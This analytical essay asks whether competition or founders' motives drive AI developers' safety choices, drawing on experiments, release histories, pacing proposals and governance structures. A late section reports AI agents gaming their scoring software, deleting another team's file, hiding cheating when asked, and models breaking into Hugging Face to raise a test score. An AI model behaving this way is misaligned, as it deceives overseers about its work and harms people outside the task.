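These models assume that people work out their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually behave. Pairs of online volunteers played rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

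Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, or each player got 50 if they tied. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

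In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would each earn about 59 units. If both always chose unsafe development and the maximum risk was 60%, they would each earn about 27 on average. They had a strong common interest in safety, but each was also tempted to be slightly less safe than the other, because one unsafe round against a rival who was always safe would win the whole prize with a setback risk of less than 7%.

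Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict how they would play. The researchers added the 10% level after seeing the early results. Players at that level behaved differently, apparently choosing unsafe development more often.

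The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. In the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, the effect was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often only in some circumstances, mainly when both players had just chosen safe development. This effect was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to repeat it than those who were behind.

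The experiment is weak evidence that competition outweighs motives, because the researchers never varied competition. Every participant had one rival and the same prize for beating them. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize, nobody can tell how much of the unsafe play came from race pressure and how much from the higher pay in each round. Even the copying may not have been caused by the rival's last move, since both players were reacting to everything earlier in their race.

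The participants were also ordinary volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, who risked a small payment rather than other people's lives, so they are poor stand-ins for a chief executive. Still, their choices slightly support the argument, because people without a founder's ambition or belief in a mission frequently chose unsafe development, even at the highest level of risk.

### Who survives selection

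The models explain why the same people would act differently under pressure, but competition also changes who is in the race, through selection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that the least cautious party may determine the outcome for everyone. Philosophers call this second problem, in which one party's decision affects everyone, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

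Entry into the industry probably also selects for confidence. Trout expects overconfidence and the winner's curse to be common in a young industry with many startups. The winner's curse is the tendency for auctions to be won by whoever most overestimates the prize's value. A founder who raises billions for AI research has likewise outbid people with lower hopes or greater fears.

Selection does not have to favour recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk to an unsafe winner was 10%, players who were always unsafe took over. The most successful strategy at higher risks was to copy the rival after the first move, which was unsafe when the maximum risk was 60% and safe when it was 90%. Selection will therefore work against careless developers if they bear enough of the harm themselves, which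 frontier developers currently do not. The simulation also matched the volunteers' behaviour best when selection was too weak for any strategy to drive out the others.

Competition can eliminate a real company more easily than it can remove the company's founder. Outside shareholders who dislike a slower pace can't vote out Anthropic's founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff's loyalty and the value of their shares seem to have affected the outcome more than any competitor did.

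These examples suggest that a cautious founder with firm legal control could stay in charge for years. The company might lose customers and researchers, and eventually its place at the frontier, but the founder's choices would have time to make a difference. The conclusion that replacing the people would change little is true only if competition quickly pushes out newcomers who act differently.

Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began with promises about safety and the public good, ended up in an arms race for market share. The argument from competition predicts this outcome, but it would also be likely if the founders' ideals had always been weaker than they sounded, or had faded with success.

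### Whether leaders are replaceable

If competition decides everything, a company that loses a leader should carry on much as before. OpenAI lost Sutskever, its chief scientist, in May 2024 and Mira Murati, its technology chief, that September, yet it remained at the frontier. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), Sutskever raised more than $1 billion for his next company, Safe Superintelligence. Neither that company nor Murati's Thinking Machines is among the five leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks. Leaders apparently have more influence over the frontier while they work at an established organisation with chips, customers and several thousand staff than after they leave it.

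The enormous pay offers of 2025 are compatible with this argument. A company would hardly offer $200 million for somebody it could easily replace, but the offers reflect what a researcher is worth to one company in its contest with the others. Suppose that leading the market would be worth $10 billion to Meta, and that a particular researcher would raise its chance of leading by three percentage points. Meta could sensibly pay up to $300 million for that researcher. If the researcher's former employer lost the same three points, the industry as a whole might advance no faster than before.

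Whether researchers can be replaced also depends on how many leave. When a single researcher resigns, the employer hires another, so a researcher who says "if I don't do it, someone else will" is usually right. If half of the people able to build the most advanced models resigned together and refused to work for a competitor, their employers would be unable to replace them for some time. The support for "Pacing the Frontier" makes a collective refusal at least imaginable, though employees gave up far less by signing than they would by resigning.

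Individuals probably also had more influence when the field was smaller. A chief executive who takes over a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts inherits its strategy. In 2015 there were no such commitments, and a few people could decide whether another laboratory would exist.

### How much choice a race leaves

Strong competitive pressure can still leave developers room to make different decisions. In the Armstrong model, the further ahead a leader is, the more safety precautions it can take and still stay ahead. American frontier companies are usually a few months apart, which suggests that the leader could spend some weeks on precautions without losing its place.

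Anthropic tested this argument in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that the company had merely reached a natural gap in its schedule, which outsiders cannot easily check.

A delay that is expensive for one company may barely postpone dangerous AI capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that Anthropic's delay will postpone them by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on making models more capable. Lifland thinks that keeping this up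 while progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic evidently had a choice in both cases, but by these estimates neither decision makes much difference to the timing.

Amodei believes that one company can do much more by changing what its rivals want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This "Race to the Top", as he calls it, would use competition to spread caution, but it requires rivals to compete for scarce staff who care about safety.

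The mechanism is plausible, since leading researchers are scarce and can change jobs easily. But Amodei has an obvious interest in believing in it, and he gives no examples that an outsider could verify. He also admits that, although his influence on other companies is greatest when Anthropic leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors offer some theoretical support. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals slow down too because they have less need to hurry. A promise that the firm could quietly abandon would not have this effect. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators could make promises to move slowly easier to believe. Joint promises also face a legal difficulty. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, says that some forms of coordination between companies would need the government's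 help to be legal.

The legal obstacle to a joint pause is separate from race pressure. Felstead explains that competition law may treat an agreement to pause development as a restriction of output, which is what cartels do to raise prices. Fear of prosecution could deter developers from cooperating on safety even where the law would allow it. If so, some of the failure to cooperate that seems to result from competition is due to competition law, which lawmakers could change.

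Companies under the same pressure also ask for different things. In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two positions are compatible, and stating a position is easier than acting on it, but the statements do show that competition has not forced the companies to hold a single view of what should happen next.

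### Distrust and the origin of the race

Anyone who runs a frontier developer today faces competitors, but several of those competitors exist because their founders distrusted Google or one another. Musk feared in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he saw as its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over safety concerns and personal wounds, according to To Vima.

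These founders can defend their decision to keep racing more easily than their decision to start. In the example of the two laboratories, the distrusted rival might have carried a risk of 12% instead of 20% if it had been alone and under no pressure to hurry. When the second laboratory enters and both race, the total risk is 15%. The newcomer has therefore made the world more dangerous by entering, even though it is right that it is the safer of the two and that slowing down now would make things worse.

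The founders could answer that Google would have had other competitors anyway. Meta and several Chinese companies have also built powerful models, and their interest in AI did not depend on a dispute in San Francisco. If those companies would have hurried Google just as much, a more careful competitor could have lowered the total risk. But it is impossible to know how soon they would have started without OpenAI's example, and the case for founding OpenAI and Anthropic depends heavily on that timing.

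Some of the founders' distrust may be justified, but not all of it can be, because when two developers each consider the other more dangerous, at most one is right. Distrust can also be good for business. To Vima reports that Anthropic internally calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, which gives its staff a reason to keep believing that the rivals are unhealthy.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", but this promise is unlikely to end the race. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor fit this description, and for a decade its leaders and their rivals have judged that the others do not.

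## Release decisions under competition

If competition outweighs individual motives, a developer should change its conduct once it faces a serious competitor, even with the same people in charge. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 comes close to testing this. Within weeks, it turned conversational AI from a research subject into a mass market, while Google and Anthropic kept the same leaders.

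### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had chatbots well before ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020, and in May 2021 the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, without letting the public use it. According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, two of the engineers responsible, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public release. Executives refused, saying the software did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

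Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because it risked more harm to its reputation, CNBC reported. Google soon moved away from that position. The New York Times reported in December that management had declared a "code red", and in January that the company planned to speed up product reviews and reconsider how much risk it would accept.

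Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT launched. The promotional material contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press reported it. Bloomberg later reported that an employee who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, the manager in charge of reviewing AI risks, had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment.

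Personal ambition does not explain this history well. Anyone at Google who wanted credit for being first had reason to favour a release in 2021. De Freitas and Shazeer did favour one, but they lost the argument.

The profit motive fits both Google's restraint and its later haste. Search and related services earned Google $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements, so Google's owners had little to gain from one until a rival offered it. After that, waiting could have lost them a great deal of revenue. Race pressure would produce the same haste, and the two explanations can't be separated here because the rival that created the pressure also threatened the revenue.

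Google's concern for safety may well have been sincere in 2021, but it did not determine what the company did in 2023, when it released Bard on a version of the same LaMDA model. Google had learned from ChatGPT that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, which was a good reason to release one but not to do it so quickly. The comparison between 2021 and 2023 is imperfect because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to advise on strategy. But Sundar Pichai was chief executive throughout, and Google's conduct changed in about two months.

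### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had held Claude back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI, and that it was now offering Claude because the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Claude launched publicly that month, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic reported.

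In 2022, Anthropic decided to wait rather than release a chatbot, although a release could have put it months ahead of ChatGPT and won over many of ChatGPT's customers. Belief in its mission fits that decision much better than profit or ambition, which would both have favored a release. The sacrifice was less obvious at the time, because even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Anthropic was also a small research company that had just raised $580 million, so it had no urgent need for sales.

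The founders' reason for keeping Claude private, to avoid starting a race, no longer applied once ChatGPT had started one. By waiting longer, Anthropic would have lost customers without slowing its competitors. The founders reversed their decision while professing the same beliefs, and competition is the most natural explanation.

Their need for capital was growing at the same time. In April 2023 TechCrunch described an investor document in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion. Anthropic argued in it that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay behind.

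Amodei's argument that a leading company has more influence over its rivals explains why Anthropic went on to lead the field, which neither ChatGPT nor the wish to avoid a race does. But the same argument would suit a founder who simply wanted to win. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. The 2022 delay is a good example, though it ended once a competitor had made further delay commercially costly.

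### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that in May 2024 the company tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. Some employees complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, though it was not the best way to do the testing.

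In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months in the past. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The reply is partly plausible. Software can run in a day tests that used to take people weeks, and GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4, so there was less to discover. But automation speeds up only tests that already exist, and it does not help find dangers that take a skilled person two months to notice. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, two weeks after the Financial Times report.

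OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Launching two days later would have lost OpenAI almost no sales, but Google would have had the public's attention first. Race pressure and the wish for recognition therefore explain the exact date better than revenue does. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, both left the week of the launch, so selection may have contributed to the later cuts in testing time.

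OpenAI's own rules are stronger evidence of race pressure than the accounts of anonymous employees, who may have grievances. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model requires. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and announce the decision publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

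### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had to pause training because its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Almost any company would stop after such an accident, so we can infer little about OpenAI's motives from the pause. Anthropic had also announced temporary changes of pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

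The measures that Amodei announced on November 30 are more revealing, because by his account no incident prompted them. The training delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

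*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. Researchers are scarce and valuable to frontier developers, and RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, counts this move among several costly steps beyond the delay itself.

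A company that wanted only to maximise near-term profit or stay ahead of OpenAI would have done none of this. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the cost of the delay. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate but all of it came six weeks late, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. The true cost is probably much smaller because, as Rojas points out, the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

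The timing also fits an explanation based on Anthropic's need for capital. In September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it made its filters less intrusive after customers complained. It listed its shares in November, and by the end of that month it was holding back new models because its filters were not good enough. A company that has already raised its money can disappoint customers at less risk. But Amodei had called for a slowdown before the listing, when doing so might have alarmed investors, so he was not simply waiting until the company had raised the money.

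The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The sacrifice is also limited, because a company that keeps doing other research for six weeks does not fall six weeks behind.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own calculations on the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

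| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
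| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Amodei has proposed legally requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would gain only about four months, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risks.

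The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

These criticisms make a persuasive case that the measures are not enough. They are weaker evidence about motives, because a sincere developer under race pressure would also choose small steps that its rivals could not exploit. So would a developer that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much. A longer delay while a rival was gaining customers would be much harder to explain as public relations.

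### Why both companies ask for joint limits

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that "every frontier lab should be willing" to promise the same (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

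A joint limit lets a leading developer slow down without losing its lead. Suppose one developer is 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival. If it alone delays its next model by six weeks, it loses half its lead. If both delay by six weeks, it keeps the whole lead and both have more time for safety work. A leader would prefer the joint delay whether they cared about safety, money or fame. The requests for common rules are therefore what we would expect under race pressure, but they are very weak evidence of which of these goals the leaders have.

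The design of the rules could be more informative. A waiting period holds back all developers equally, whereas a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so a developer in second place has a selfish reason to favour a ceiling. OpenAI proposes ceilings, but Anthropic's Amodei also supports blocking models that cross certain thresholds without better safeguards, so the two companies' positions do not follow neatly from self-interest. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would directly restrict the activity their competitive position depends on.

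Any limit also needs a measure that rivals can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed value until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

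Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, regards the disclosure as a real disadvantage to the company. On December 4 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea but objected to using loss alone as the limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

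The exchange is a small exception to the industry's growing secrecy. It makes sense for firms that would prefer a joint slowdown, because Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint is easier to sustain when each firm can see what the other is doing. But each company measured itself, whereas Anthropic had set a stricter condition earlier in 2026, when it floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, all the leading developers would have to take part, and there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

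Giansiracusa may be right, and it is hard to prove him wrong while the condition remains unmet. Until the others accept, a company gives up little by asking for joint rules. If a company refused a workable agreement, fear of its rivals would no longer be a sufficient excuse.

### Whether companies in the same market differ in care

Figures that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026 suggest that developers selling similar products to similar customers are not equally careful, so competition seems to leave them some room for choice. The figures measure reward hacking, which means that an AI agent cheats instead of doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the software that scores its work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents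 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
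| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but this is weak evidence that they care more about cheating than Google does, because rates vary widely among models from the same company. Two Google models had rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, a gap of almost 55 percentage points, while the best models from OpenAI and Google differ by about 7 points. Google's owners, leaders and rivals were much the same for both of its models, so a difference in corporate motive cannot explain the gap between them. Differences in the models' size, age and training are more likely reasons. Anthropic's models also vary, from 4.1% to 14.1%.

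The smaller differences may partly be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, the top of which nearly reaches the best Google result. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted in material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

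When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI had a particularly strong reason to reduce cheating after July, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better score on a test.

A low rate of cheating is also good for business. A customer who pays for an agent to fix a program wants the program fixed, and will complain or leave if the agent only makes it look fixed. Profit and concern for safety both give developers a reason to build honest agents, so success on this test is not evidence of one motive over the other.

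Safeguards against biological weapons are a better test of whether a developer cares about outsiders, because most victims of an attack would not be its customers. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get help with such weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI did better here too, but the law, public opinion and the fear of a disaster traced to its product give even a selfish company reasons to block these requests. Test results can show that one developer achieved more than another, but to judge how hard each one tried, observers would also need to know how much money and time it gave to safety, and what it did when a test failed shortly before a launch.

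## Whether nonprofit and public benefit structures change conduct

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all looked for a legal structure that would keep the pursuit of profit from determining how they develop AI. Such a structure gives the final say to people who do not answer to investors. It can change a company's conduct only if those people are willing to turn down money and the company still follows their decisions when they do.

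### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated goal was to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. In 2019 they moved the staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of this subsidiary (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

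The subsidiary was a capped-profit company. Investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high hardly weakens the profit motive at lower returns, because an investor who has made ten times their money still gains from making twenty. It matters only after extraordinary success, which OpenAI has had, with its valuation rising from $1 billion when Khosla made his early investment to $1.25 trillion. If profits ever justify that valuation, the first backers' returns would reach the cap unless later share issues had shrunk their stakes by more than 90%.

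In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing the cap and ending the nonprofit's control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap, according to Fried and Reiter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, insisted that the nonprofit stay in control. The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 removed the cap for investors. It gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

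OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation. Delaware law does not specify how its directors should balance profit, the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

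### Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's failed plan

Anthropic's founders set the company up as a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect and remove directors. That power grew in stages, from one of five directors to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

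A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to this provision, which Anthropic calls a failsafe and Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The founders now hold just over half the votes on most matters, so outside investors would presumably need their help to use it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. Until then, the trust protects the mission much better from outside investors than from the founders.

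DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and then spent years trying to regain some independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. It had covered DeepMind's losses, including by writing off a £1.1 billion debt in 2019, and the founders had no legal right to leave with the laboratory. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

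| Organisation | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's own directors | State attorneys general, through the courts |
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's directors, who controlled the business | State attorneys general, through the courts |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The foundation | The foundation and its safety committee; two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year |
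| Anthropic since its listing | The trust elects most of them | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | It is a division of Alphabet, whose shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's founders, who hold a majority of its votes |

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power against the company's management in November 2023. Its six members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At noon on Friday, November 17, the other four dismissed Altman in a video call that did not include Brockman. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it learned of the dismissal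 only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft and other investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The directors were probably within their legal rights, because they owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

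On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, signed the letter. So did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now said he regretted it. On Wednesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and every director except D'Angelo gave up their seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

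The directors gave in because the staff's threat to leave had changed what they could achieve, not because a court or shareholder vote overruled them. The threat was credible because Microsoft had enough money and computing power to employ everyone. If the directors held out, most of OpenAI's researchers would continue the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. A director who cared only about the mission could sensibly have preferred to yield, since a nonprofit board would then still control OpenAI, though with different members.

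The employees had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. Investors were pulling out of the planned purchase of staff shares and considering whether to value the company at zero, but the letter does not show how many signed for the money.

The directors also weakened their own position. They had not prepared Microsoft for the dismissal, gave the staff no convincing reason for it, and chose an interim chief executive who soon sided against them. A board that had explained itself and lined up a committed successor might have prevailed, so the crisis is weaker evidence against nonprofit control than it first appears.

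The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman may not have been a clear conflict between safety and profit. Fried and Reiter cite press accounts of directors who worried that Altman was commercialising AI too hastily and keeping them uninformed. Some of them learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. In March 2024, however, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review after Altman's return, so it had an interest in the result, but the directors' own statement had also been about honesty.

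### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, offers an explanation for why a board without shareholders gave way within five days. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of publicly traded companies to abandon their social commitments. In their theory, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by making it dirty. Small shareholders know that their few shares will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan may accept the higher price. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate such bids and make the company dirty themselves.

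OpenAI was not publicly traded, and its investors could not elect the board. The chapter therefore attributes the drift there to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own large stakes in future profits. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to want a stable employer, but one with valuable shares gains much more if a risky project succeeds, and can threaten to leave. Suppliers of computing power can be just as indispensable. Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both protected their boards from shareholders while giving shares to the employees and suppliers they depended on most.

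Anthropic has since gone further in that direction. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on November 20. Google, which is both a supplier and a competitor, bought about $10 billion. Such companies can press Anthropic for growth in several ways that its trustees do not control.

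The mechanism is plausible, but the chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI is openly speculative. Owning shares also does not stop employees from caring about other things, since many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" hold valuable stock.

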